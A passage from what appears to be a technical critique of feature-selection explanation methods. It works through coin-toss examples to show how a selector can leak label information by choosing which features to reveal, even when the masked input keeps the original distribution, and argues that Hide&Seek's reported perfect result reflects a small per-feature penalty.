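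The fill makes the position code useless. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, which is worse than always showing coin 1. Steering still raises accuracy, however. When the visible coin is chosen at random, all three faces in z agree a quarter of the time, and they match the true majority in 75% of those cases. In the remaining cases, the more common face in z matches the true majority 58.3% of the time, for an overall average of 62.5%. If the visible coin always agrees with the true majority, the two match rates rise to 100% and 66.7%, for an average of 75%.

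In both cases, z is equally likely to be any of the eight combinations of heads and tails, just like x. No detector could find the real coin more than one time in three. The distribution of z alone cannot rule out leakage, because steering changes how z relates to the label.

In Puli and colleagues' example, coin c determines whether the label follows coin a or coin b. Here too, filling the hidden coins with fresh tosses still rewards the selector for hiding c. If the selector may show only one coin, always showing a gives an average log-likelihood of −0.61. Showing whichever coin the label follows, and never c, raises it to −0.51. Again, z has exactly the same distribution as x.

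With room for two coins, showing c as well raises the score to −0.33, so the selector would do that unless the penalty per feature were above 0.18. On the synthetic datasets, Hide&Seek's penalty per feature never exceeded 0.3/11, or about 0.03. Its perfect record on x₁₁ therefore comes from tests where showing a control-flow feature added only a small penalty. Ellinson and colleagues did not test for steering.
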